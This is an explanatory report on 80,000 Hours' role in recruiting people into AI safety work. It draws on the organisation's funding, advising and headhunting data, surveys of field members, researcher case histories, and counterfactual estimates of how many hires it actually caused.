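# 80,000 Hours' influence on who works in AI safety

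## What is 80,000 Hours, and how does it bring people into AI safety work?

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Since early 2025 it has focused mostly on the risks of advanced AI, and it tries to move people into AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems.

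Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. According to its About page, the two gave a lecture that February on some early ideas about career choice, several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, and some asked them to set up an organisation. A full-time team followed in 2012. The organisation considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others, using evidence and reasoning. Until 1 April 2025 it was legally a project of Effective Ventures, the umbrella group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

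It is now independent and has its own boards, whose membership shows its close ties to places where its readers may end up working. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced the split, its new directors included the deputy director of talent and operations at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a staff member of its main funder, and a former chief executive of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

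That main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the organisation had received about £45 million by January 2026, and Coefficient Giving was the only donor above £20 million. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million, so Coefficient Giving's share is probably well over half. The foundation also funds some of the organisations that hire people for AI safety work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the safety nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. When the field grows, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of 80,000 Hours' recruiting from the effect of the salaries the foundation funds.

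### The turn to AI

The founders of 80,000 Hours began with global health. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls that data on how much some health treatments outperform others eventually led him to found the organisation. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute then introduced the group to the ideas behind longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important moral aims. Those ideas led naturally to concern about dangers that could end civilisation, including AI.

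80,000 Hours took up AI gradually. In 2015 it decided that technical AI safety researchers were one of the scarcest kinds of people in its community, and it published a guide to the career. By the end of 2016 it had identified 46 people with a relevant technical background who wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours (80,000 Hours, 2016). One had taken a job at a leading AI company, and another at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

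80,000 Hours says it has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. But of the 32 career changes from 2015 and 2016 that it scored highest, 16 were moves into effective altruism organisations and only four involved AI: two people in safety research, one helping to build the field, and one starting graduate study in machine learning.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours published *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The organisation argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade (until January 2026 the text read "by 2030") and that people could still influence the laws and norms around it. It planned to keep its old articles on other subjects online but write very few new ones. The change was smaller for its advisors, who already gave priority to people interested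 in AI risk, than for its podcast, which was still covering many subjects.

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours names three main concerns: AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes easier to create. It hopes to help by working out which roles matter most, reaching people, explaining why and how to contribute, getting them into those roles, and keeping them up to date afterwards.

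### From a first article to a job

People worried about AI can find 80,000 Hours' career advice through articles such as *Feel powerless about AI risk?* by the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026). The article mostly addresses people who can't change jobs, but it links to the organisation's AI careers page for those who can. That page, *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, lists nine AI-focused paths, including technical research, governance, security, hardware and grantmaking.

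She could also have started with the podcast or a video. The first long film on the organisation's newer YouTube channel, about a scenario called AI 2027, drew over three million views in its first month. Wherever she starts, the only record is one more visit or view, plus an email address if she signs up for the newsletter. That alone isn't enough to connect her with a job she takes two years later.

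Next she applies to speak to an advisor. The form takes about ten minutes and asks about her current thinking on her career. 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* explains that an automated system helps with the first sift, using criteria that staff developed from more than 20,000 applications they had read by hand. When the system is confident enough, its decision can stand without human review. Most applications don't lead to a call. In 2024, 80,000 Hours recorded 9,444 applications and 1,317 calls. By November 2026, according to its page *Talk through what's happening in AI*, the service was concentrating on people who could make a difference soon, often with at least five years' work experience. It offers everyone else an AI advisor. The engineer has eight years' experience and gets a call.

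According to 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a job advert from May 2026, an advisor holds ten to twelve of these conversations a week and has to judge on the spot which introduction or piece of pushback is most likely to change what the person does next. The organisation has much better records at this stage. It now has her name, a date, and her plans before the call in her own words, which are the closest thing to a baseline in the whole process. Afterwards it can ask her how useful the call was (the average in 2024 was 6.03 out of 7) and whether she changed course. Of the people it has advised, 76% report changing their plans to something with a higher impact. But that figure includes changes into any field and relies on people's own judgement of what they did and whether it was an improvement.

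The advisor may then introduce her to someone. *How to have high impact conversations*, a forum post by the then head of the advising team, describes what these introductions are for. Some connect a candidate with a hiring manager. In looser ones, a person already in the field describes the daily work, explains how they got in, or makes the move seem possible for somebody like her. 80,000 Hours made more than 1,500 introductions in 2025. Each begins with an email that gives both people some background, which leaves a record that they were put in touch. That email doesn't show what came of the conversation, and the engineer herself may not remember later how much it mattered.

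80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which lists vacancies that employers have already advertised. Staff check a list of organisations' hiring pages and take suggestions. They normally spend less than a minute on a familiar kind of role at an employer they know. They endorse the roles they list but not necessarily the employers, a distinction that matters most for jobs at AI companies. The board can show people employers they had never heard of, or just save them an evening's searching. In either case, 80,000 Hours records only a click, because applications go to the employer.

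In headhunting, a hiring manager describes a role, software searches a database of candidates, and a member of staff refines the list. 80,000 Hours ran this service from 2018 to January 2021, paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023. By August 2026 the database held more than 16,000 people, and in the previous quarter the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations, according to De Santis in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*. Roughly half of the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in the database. If the engineer is in it, the influence of headhunting is easier to trace than that of any other service, because her name is on a list and the hiring manager can say whether they already knew of her.

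When someone gets a job with 80,000 Hours' help, 80,000 Hours is not a party to the contract and may never hear about it. It learns about hires from employer surveys, among other sources, and thinks the true number from its job board could be up to three times what it has tracked. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 also includes fellowships, contract work, volunteer positions and scholarships in its tally of placements.

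### Introducing, persuading and matching

The engineer's story combines three things that 80,000 Hours can do for a person: introduce them to AI risk, lead them to decide to work on it if they already knew about it, and match them to a particular vacancy. Real people often get these from different sources, as some of the cases in the 2016 review show.

Frances Ding first met effective altruism through a student society in 2014, when she was a Harvard undergraduate and fairly sure she would become a doctor. She turned towards AI after reading 80,000 Hours' articles on AI safety and then receiving a workshop and coaching from the organisation in April 2016. 80,000 Hours did a good deal to persuade her, and her professors and the local group also encouraged her. At the end of 2016 she had a place on a machine learning programme at Cambridge but no job in the field yet.

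In Ben Garfinkel's case, by contrast, one organisation was involved at every step. He was about to graduate from Yale without a firm next step when a member of staff met him at an 80,000 Hours event. The staff member told him to take AI risk seriously, suggested a book on it, introduced him to someone at a research group called the Global Priorities Project and recommended that he apply there. He got the job. Both cases come from a selection of the highest-rated examples that 80,000 Hours had permission to publish, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

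The distinction matters because each kind of evidence measures something different. Surveys that ask people how they first got involved mostly measure introductions. 80,000 Hours has long counted plan changes, which are major career decisions that people say they might not have made without it, and over 3,000 people have reported one. Placements measure how often people are matched with jobs. An experienced alignment researcher who finds a new post through the job board counts as a placement, even though 80,000 Hours didn't introduce her to the field or change her mind. A student who reads one article, switches to computer science and joins a safety team six years later may not be counted at all.

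### How large it is

The organisation grew a lot between 2020 and 2024. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3,451,562 | 4,585,338 | 6,610,707 |
| Advising applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies listed | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
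| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Costs (US dollars) | 3.15 million | 6.66 million | 10.38 million |

By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had 50 staff. Twelve worked in career services (advising, the job board and headhunting) and 17 worked on the podcast, videos and website.

None of this shows that 80,000 Hours changed anyone's career. The organisation says it had over 10 million readers up to early 2026, and estimates that only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI. Even if all of those workers had read the site before entering the field, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of its readers. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship, and its marketing as a whole reached hundreds of millions of people, but in 2025 it concluded that the adverts were not attracting promising users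 cheaply enough and cut them back.

### Who hires, and how else people get in

Three kinds of employer matter when judging 80,000 Hours' influence. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and also employ safety researchers and policy staff. Safety nonprofits, such as Redwood Research, METR and the Center for AI Safety, do research, testing or advocacy outside these companies. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluate models and advise ministers. 80,000 Hours names employers of all three kinds among the places where its former advisees now work.

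All of them also hire people who came some other way. University groups introduce students to the subject, as one did for Ding. Online forums and conferences play a similar role for people who have left university or never had a group nearby. Madeleine L (2026) collected advice, mainly from one-to-one meetings at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, and posted it on two forums to help others, as *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*. She summarized how to get in as "Do things. Ideally with other people."

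Training fellowships are closer to apprenticeships. The best known is probably MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with established researchers. There are now many such schemes, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists fellowships, residencies, policy programmes and courses for people outside the usual pipeline of doctorates, laboratory internships and personal referrals. Employers run some of them. Anthropic has a paid residency for established technical leaders, and the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* include workshops, fellowships and material for students. Companies can still hire people with machine learning doctorates onto safety teams as they would onto any other team, and those people may never have heard of 80,000 Hours.

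These routes overlap a good deal. A student might hear about AI risk at a university group, read 80,000 Hours for a year, join MATS after finding it on the 80,000 Hours job board, and then go to work for their MATS mentor. 80,000 Hours could count that person as a placement from the day they joined MATS, MATS could count them as an alum, and the university group could reasonably claim some credit too.

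## What do people in the field say brought them there?

One way to divide the credit among 80,000 Hours, university groups and training programmes is to ask the people they helped. Three surveys have done something like this, and 80,000 Hours lists all three among its main sources of evidence of its impact. None was designed to cover AI safety staff in particular. The closest is a late 2020 survey by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, of people who mostly did longtermist work or were interested in doing it.

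### Who answered the 2020 survey

To find respondents, Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and several other fields to recommend others with promising careers, ideally ones they had become aware of since mid-2017. It then invited 242 people, offered each $200, and received responses from 217, or about 90%. That rate is high for a questionnaire that probably took most people around three hours, so the few who didn't reply can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters more, because it excluded any safety researcher unknown to the people Open Philanthropy consulted, perhaps because she had come straight from a machine learning doctorate.

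*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) pools respondents from all fields in its results on influence, so those results can't be read as results for AI researchers alone. The survey sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to aim for. Three of the categories concerned AI: technical research, policy, and a catch-all that included forecasting and other jobs at AI labs. Other categories covered broader policy work, global priorities research, and building the effective altruism community. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest or experience in more than one area, and a large group were too undecided to place.

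The group was also unusually academic. Some 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities. They were much more engaged with effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, than people who answer general surveys of that movement.

### Four measures of influence

Open Philanthropy asked people what had most increased the good they expected to do in the world, compared with siblings or classmates who had started out in a similar position. It did not ask what had brought them into AI safety. They could name anything, such as a friend, a book or a supportive family. They saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups only later in the questionnaire, and rated each one. The answers gave four measures.

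| Measure | What it counts | Did people see the list first? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | The four things each person thought had helped most, of any kind | No |
| Mentions | How many people brought something up anywhere in their open answers | No |
| Impact points | Ratings of how much each of the 34 influences helped or hindered | Yes |
| Top influences | The three influences from the list that helped each person most | Yes |

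A rating of "slightly helped" added 1 impact point to an influence's total, "helped" added 3 and "helped a lot" added 10, while the three matching degrees of hindrance subtracted 1, 3 and 10. Each person could use the most extreme ratings up to three times. They could also give one influence several ratings, which Open Philanthropy averaged. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for 80,000 Hours therefore added (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point to its total. An influence's score was its total as a share of the points for all influences.

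On this scale, one person whose career 80,000 Hours transformed counts as much as ten whom it influenced slightly. This choice of weights will appeal to anyone who thinks people exaggerate small influences. A flatter scale would have favoured things that many people found mildly useful.

Open Philanthropy also produced a version of each measure that gave more weight to people whose careers its advisors thought were likely to do more good. It described these judgements as highly uncertain, and they could change the rankings considerably. OpenAI did very well on the weighted measures, largely because its employees tended to get high weights and to rate it highly.

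### How 80,000 Hours did

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts 80,000 Hours in an unranked top group of seven, based on all four measures. The others were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. A second tier, which included OpenAI and the forum LessWrong, did as well on some measures but worse on others. Open Philanthropy ran another survey in 2023, and a member of its staff later said the two surveys together were good evidence that LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, have had a lot of impact on careers in AI safety.

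No influence got more than 10% of the impact points, though an even split between 34 influences would have given each about 3%. If every respondent had given 80,000 Hours the full 10 points and spread another 90 over everything else, it would have influenced all of them and still got only 10% of the total. Still, the 10% maximum does count against the idea that one organisation built the field. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy's staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over 100 times as influential as the rest, but the best performers got about 40 times as many points as the worst.

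In response to the open question, people listed 867 top factors, only about half of which had any clear connection to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. Going by Rose's rounded figures, all the organisations together received roughly 15% of the listings, and discussion platforms, which include the local and university groups, received about 4%. Since Rose also found that people listed groups far more often than anything else among the 34 influences, 80,000 Hours presumably got less than 4%. Even so, as many as one respondent in six could have named it among the four most important factors in their story.

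This measure probably understates the influence of 80,000 Hours' advisors. When someone listed coaching from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy usually gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach as an individual. Conversations and other direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign to a named person, organisation, work or platform, and an unknown share of that went to 80,000 Hours staff.

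Besides 80,000 Hours, university groups are the most obvious candidates for the credit. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had been in some contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 different groups. Respondents gave university groups 64% of all the impact points that went to groups, or 76% in the weighted version. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% weighted. Those four had existed for longer than many of the others, so they had more time to help people, and a fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. The influence of groups also overlaps with that of 80,000 Hours, because groups can assign its articles as reading in their introductory courses.

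Most people said they first met these ideas through friends, books or websites. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases. Everyone whom Open Philanthropy recorded as arriving through 80,000 Hours had found its website, rather than its advisors or podcast. Many of them couldn't remember how they found it or didn't say. Two had followed a friend's recommendation, and four had searched online for something about careers that do good, so 80,000 Hours seems to have introduced at least those four to the ideas.

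### How far to trust the answers

The ranking of influences depended on whether Open Philanthropy showed people a list of them. On the weighted measures, local and university groups ranked first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when people answered without a list, but fell to fourth or seventh once people had seen one. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. In a sample of 50 questionnaires, about a fifth of people picked an influence from the list over one they had earlier named, unprompted, as a top factor.

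Seeing an organisation's name may remind people of help they had forgotten, or lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organisation. Open Philanthropy recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. But the unprompted answers are more useful for judging 80,000 Hours, because it tied for first place on one unprompted measure, apparently the one based on mentions. Its high standing therefore doesn't depend on respondents having just read its name, although they all knew who was asking and could guess what would interest a funder of effective altruism.

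A more serious limitation is the age of the influences people reported. Rose thinks most of them happened between 2015 and 2018, and the median respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015. For much of that period 80,000 Hours was a website with a small advising service. It hadn't yet started headhunting, and its podcast only began in 2017. Even in 2020 it held less than a quarter as many advising calls as in 2024. People who have entered the field since then encountered a larger organisation, but the field had also grown, with more training fellowships that could also have influenced them.

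The survey also mostly covers people who succeeded in entering the field. Someone who read 80,000 Hours, tried for a year to get into AI safety and gave up would probably not have been invited, and neither would someone whom its articles put off the field altogether. So the survey can show that 80,000 Hours often appears in the histories of people who got in, but not how often reading it leads to getting in or whether those people would have got in anyway.

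Open Philanthropy was assessing organisations that it funded, including 80,000 Hours. It could see who had filled in each questionnaire, so anyone hoping for a grant had some reason to speak well of the organisations it favoured. Leaders at 80,000 Hours gave feedback on the survey's design, and some of the advisors who recommended respondents worked at organisations listed in the survey.

These ties call for caution, but probably don't justify discarding the results. Open Philanthropy wanted the answers to help it decide what to fund, so flattering ones would have cost it money. Its instructions encouraged criticism. It also let 80,000 Hours use the questionnaire in its own evaluation to survey people it particularly wanted to hear from, but kept those answers out of the published analysis.

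### Effective altruists and 80,000 Hours users

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is larger and open to anyone in the movement. In its 2024 edition, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism, up from about 20% in 2014. That was the highest share for any factor, ahead of personal contacts at 45% and the charity evaluator GiveWell at 34%. But respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, and those who chose any picked 3.7 on average. When asked to name the one place they first heard of effective altruism, only 16% chose 80,000 Hours.

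Some of that support reflects how people found the survey, since 18.5% of respondents came to it through 80,000 Hours. When those respondents are excluded, the share calling the organisation important falls from 59% to 53%, and the share who first heard of effective altruism there falls from 16% to 11.5%. The organisation remains at the top of the list of important factors, so its own promotion of the survey explains only a small part of the result.

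The larger problem is that getting involved in effective altruism isn't the same as entering AI safety. Many respondents care most about global poverty or animals, and many people at AI companies have never been involved in the movement. The 59% therefore can't serve as an estimate for AI safety, or even as an upper or lower limit. However, earlier editions of the survey suggested that around 60% of the movement's longtermists had previously prioritized another cause, so an article on malaria could have been a reader's first step towards a job in AI safety.

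The most favourable figure for 80,000 Hours comes from its own 2022 user survey, in which 61% of respondents named it as the resource connected with effective altruism that had most influenced their careers, while 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and on its website. It also emailed everyone it had advised and people who had said it helped them get a job, and team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. It posted some invitations on Reddit and in Facebook groups, and invited some of the people it had turned down for advice. Still, someone who had read two articles and forgotten them was much less likely to see or complete the survey than someone whose career 80,000 Hours had shaped.

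The question also left out professors, employers and anything else outside effective altruism and its surroundings. Respondents could choose several problems as among the world's most pressing, and while 59% chose AI safety and policy, 47% chose poverty and health. The survey is a reasonable guide to which resources matter to committed users of 80,000 Hours, but it's weak evidence about the AI safety workforce. The 61% figure isn't directly comparable with Open Philanthropy's results, which measure something different.

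### What individual researchers say

Interviews with AI safety researchers are more directly relevant, but the sample is tiny. The nonprofit Nonlinear interviewed eleven of them, in about 2021 or 2022 judging by the jobs they held. Three named writing by 80,000 Hours as particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Nonlinear warned that the eleven weren't a random sample. All of them knew effective altruism or the overlapping rationality community, and an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about getting into the field had inspired the project. The interviews therefore can't show what percentage of researchers 80,000 Hours influenced, but they help show what kind of influence people had in mind.

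Ethan Perez was studying computer science and looking for a way to do good with it when he came across 80,000 Hours' suggestion that machine learning research could have a large impact. He enjoyed his first project and went on to a doctorate at New York University, during which he moved towards safety, particularly after reading the paper *AI Safety via Debate*. 80,000 Hours helped bring him into machine learning, but other things seem to have led him to safety research. Whether he entered the field through 80,000 Hours depends on how much credit the earlier step deserves.

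80,000 Hours influenced Scott Emmons more directly, though he credits several sources. An ethics course and a book by Singer got him interested in utilitarianism in his first year at university. He then read *Superintelligence* and articles by 80,000 Hours, which turned a general wish to do academic research into an interest in AI safety.

Other people in the same set of interviews came to the field in quite different ways. Ramana Kumar started reading LessWrong in 2008, made contacts at a workshop and later joined DeepMind's safety team. Ondrej Bajgar became convinced that AI mattered after reading the blog *Wait But Why*, and began to worry about safety while working on machine learning at IBM. Vael Gates found the field through a research centre at Berkeley while studying for a doctorate in neuroscience.

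The fullest account of an adviser's influence is Neel Nanda's, which 80,000 Hours published. Nanda was finishing a mathematics degree at Cambridge and choosing between a master's and quantitative finance, where he had enjoyed his internships. He had been reading about the risks of AI for years but didn't know whether he wanted to work on them. According to 80,000 Hours, a call with its team made the field feel like a real option to him. The team put him in touch with researchers and helped him find an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute. He spent the year at the institute, DeepMind and Berkeley, and then took a job at Anthropic. In 2022 he joined the DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models.

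Nanda already knew about AI risk, but by this account 80,000 Hours helped persuade him and found him a first position when he was weighing a career in finance. That is much stronger evidence of influence than an appearance on the organisation's podcast, since plenty of guests didn't enter the field through 80,000 Hours. Still, the organisation chose the story and told it on a page that invites readers to apply for advice. It has acknowledged that people in its case studies may say what they think its staff want to hear, because the staff mostly gather these accounts by questioning people directly.

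Nanda's later success is harder to attribute to the call. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he credited his achievements mostly to luck, along with being in the right place at the right time and taking opportunities. He said he came to run the DeepMind team "by accident", when its leader stepped down a few months after Nanda arrived.

Perez, Emmons and Nanda are all technical researchers. Policy staff may well enter the field differently, since they have different employers and different alternatives. The closest case to a policy career is Ben Garfinkel's, from 80,000 Hours' 2016 review, but he joined a research group rather than going into government.

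80,000 Hours may also influence people indirectly, in ways they would have no reason to report. In the podcast interview, 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and that he thought seven of them now did important work at frontier AI companies and several held important government or regulatory roles. Nanda said he does most of his mentoring through MATS. If asked what brought them into AI safety, many of those 50 people would presumably name Nanda or MATS, and few would think of a careers call he had as a student.

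## How many hires can be traced to 80,000 Hours, and how many would have happened anyway?

80,000 Hours also keeps its own counts of the careers it has changed and the jobs it has helped people find. The largest count, of over 3,000 people who have reported changing their plans, is the least useful for judging its influence on AI safety, because it covers every cause 80,000 Hours has worked on and because people can change their plans without getting a new job.

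80,000 Hours gives a much lower figure on its donations page: 604 plan changes tracked by the end of 2022. It guesses that the true number was closer to 2,000, because it hears about only a fraction of them. The 604 must be based on a stricter standard than the 3,000, since the organisation had already recorded about 2,000 changes of some kind by 2018. Neither figure separates AI from other causes.

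80,000 Hours has changed its definition of a significant plan change several times. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counts 107 people up to the end of 2013. To qualify, someone had to say that 80,000 Hours had shifted their confidence in a mission, cause or next step by at least 20 percentage points. A shift from a 55% to a 75% chance of going to medical school would have been enough. In a random sample of 20, twelve had become more likely to earn money in order to donate it, and only three had become more likely to work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisation thought it had probably overstated its influence, partly because about a quarter of the 107 knew its staff personally. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* replaced this standard with one that relies on people's own belief that their impact has increased.

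### How 80,000 Hours weighed plan changes

80,000 Hours started giving plan changes points because, in a simple tally, a student who changes degree would count the same as a lawyer who joins OpenAI. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) sorted changes into categories worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how much extra good it expected its own contribution to do.

| Points | Typical change | Recorded by end of 2018 |
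|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give to charity, or changing degree subject | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate study aimed at AI safety, or a junior job at an effective altruism nonprofit | 133 |
| 100 | Taking a promising job in a priority field, such as AI strategy research at OpenAI | 20 |
| 1,000 | A similar move with about ten times the impact | 1 |

Some people appear in the table twice because anyone who moved up a category stayed in the count for the lower one. 80,000 Hours downgraded nine of the 10-point changes and recorded five cases in which it thought it had led someone to do less good.

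The number of small changes 80,000 Hours recorded depended a lot on how hard it looked for them. It recorded 487 new 1-point changes in 2018, down from 632 in 2017. In an appendix to the review, 80,000 Hours attributes the drop mainly to removing several survey appeals from its website. The number of people completing an impact survey then fell from 6,680 to 3,909.

Using the weights that 80,000 Hours considered more accurate, the few changes worth at least 100 points made up about 70% of all the points it had ever recorded. Its estimate of its own impact therefore depended mostly on what roughly 20 people would have done without it. All of them went into work on catastrophic risks or into supporting fields such as building effective altruism. Many of the 10-point changes involved AI. According to *80,000 Hours annual review released* (2017), that year's 10-point changes were mainly in technical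 AI safety, other AI roles and effective altruism.

80,000 Hours tried to allow for what would have happened anyway. It discounted each large change for the chance that the organisation had made no difference, and again for the chance that the person would have found an equally good job later. The discount could be below 20% or above 80%.

Its published cases show why the range was so wide. Cullen, a Harvard law student, was planning to go into corporate law and donate, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job offer at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought it quite unlikely that he would otherwise have taken this path. Michael Page, who became a policy adviser at OpenAI, thought that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work about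 two years early. Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, was already committed to reducing existential risk when he asked for advice. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would otherwise have taken the same path, which included a master's at Georgetown. But he would still have been working towards the same goal, perhaps by taking a less prestigious course at home.

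Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at 80,000 Hours' main funder, Coefficient Giving, then went back to several of the people behind the most valuable cases and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had credited the organisation with twice the impact it had on the plan changes it tracked. 80,000 Hours then adopted a stricter standard, which five of the changes that had earned at least 100 points, about a quarter, failed to meet.

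80,000 Hours thinks it had been especially optimistic about its influence on people with existing ties to effective altruism, because the movement often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours. This could affect many cases. Of the 22 people with 10-point changes in 2018 who said how they first heard of 80,000 Hours, eight named the movement.

Cotra's estimate is the best check on the organisation's claims because it came from going back to the people concerned. But it measures impact, so using it to halve the number of hires would be a mistake, because getting someone into the field two years earlier has an impact without changing whether they enter it.

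In 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced its points system with a quicker count based on set criteria and a deeper investigation of the most valuable changes. The points had exaggerated the organisation's influence and produced inconsistent ratings, and many donors didn't find them useful. For 2020, *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 changes that met the criteria and a net 11 new top changes. Todd also thought that the organisation had produced fewer changes in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget, and wasn't sure why.

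### Jobs found through the job board

Placements are more concrete than plan changes because someone has taken up an opportunity. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported knowing of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, and another 40 so far in 2025. The 2024 figure is about one known placement for every 6,800 clicks on a vacancy.

More recently, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Employers gave the board a median score of 8 out of 10 as a source of applicants, although they were getting more weak applicants from it than in 2024. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 20.8% of the top candidates came from the board.

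Even if the job board supplies a fifth of these organisations' top candidates, its share of their hires could be higher or lower. If an employer has one vacancy and five strong candidates, one of whom came from the board, the board has supplied 20% of the top candidates but will supply either the only hire or nobody. Over many vacancies, the two shares would match only if people from the board were as likely as the other top candidates to get an offer and accept it. Some people who found a vacancy through the board would also have seen it elsewhere.

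No breakdown of the placements by AI company, nonprofit and government body was available, but 80,000 Hours does name employers where people have found work through the board, including the nonprofits Redwood Research, METR and GovAI (the Center for the Governance of AI, where Cullen worked), as well as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its closest example to a government job is the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in US policy roles.

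AI roles may have made up a fairly small share of the placements until recently. Of about 960,000 clicks on vacancies in 2024, around 240,000 were on AI safety and policy roles. If placements were split the same way, about 35 of the 142 people would have gone into AI. This is a rough guess, because people may be more likely to apply for some kinds of job they click on than for others. The board has also given AI more prominence since then.

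### Headhunting

Headhunting produces fewer placements but better evidence about each one. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements where the search had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. Some of the later searches probably hadn't had time to produce a hire.

The test 80,000 Hours describes for some of these cases is that the employer hired someone whom it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. That is a reasonable way to establish that the search brought the two together. But 80,000 Hours describes the results in two different ways. Its donations page counts 14 cases from its 2024 searches in which someone took "a role they likely otherwise wouldn't have filled", while its review counts 15 cases of someone taking "a role that otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". The test supports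 the first description, but the second means that the role would likely have stayed empty. To support that, the employer would also have to say that it had no acceptable runner-up.

The service has grown since then. De Santis (2026) reports that it has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. This figure can't simply be added to the 24, because the periods overlap and "helped place" may be a looser standard. In one recent quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* (2026), hiring managers contacted candidates the service suggested more than 2,000 times, or about eleven times per search, so most of those contacts can't have led to a job.

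Even when employers ask 80,000 Hours for help, about half of the people they hire were never in its database, so its searches couldn't have reached them. The other half includes people who were in the database but applied on their own, so it doesn't measure the service's success.

### Two questions about what would have happened otherwise

How much difference 80,000 Hours made through a known placement depends on whether the person would have entered AI safety anyway, and whether the employer would have filled the post about as well with someone else. Cullen, for example, might never have gone into AI policy without the advice, but the Center for the Governance of AI might have found another good researcher. An experienced safety researcher who finds a new job through the board was already in the field, but could be the only person able to do that job well.

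This example uses invented percentages and treats all 181 placements as if they were in AI safety. If 60% of those people would have entered the field anyway, 80,000 Hours brought in about 72. If employers would have filled 70% of those 72 posts equally well with someone else, about 22 remain. That is closer to the number of posts for which the field would have lacked both the person and the work without 80,000 Hours.

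80,000 Hours may also not know about all the placements. It allows that its count could be too low by up to a factor of three, which would raise the 181 to 543. The next table applies the same invented percentages to both figures, and adds a more favourable pair of percentages.

| Invented assumptions | Starting from 181 | Starting from 543 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% would have entered anyway; employers would have filled 70% of the remaining posts equally well | 22 | 65 |
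| 30% would have entered anyway; employers would have filled 30% of the remaining posts equally well | 89 | 266 |

None of these four numbers is an estimate, but the largest is twelve times the smallest, and the placement counts are consistent with all of them.

The share of hires that would have happened anyway probably varies by type of job. A popular junior research post may have several runners-up who are nearly as good as the person hired, whereas employers find it hard to recruit experienced research managers and heads of operations. If a runner-up takes another safety job instead of leaving the field, the hire can add somebody to the workforce even when the employer could easily have filled the post with someone else.

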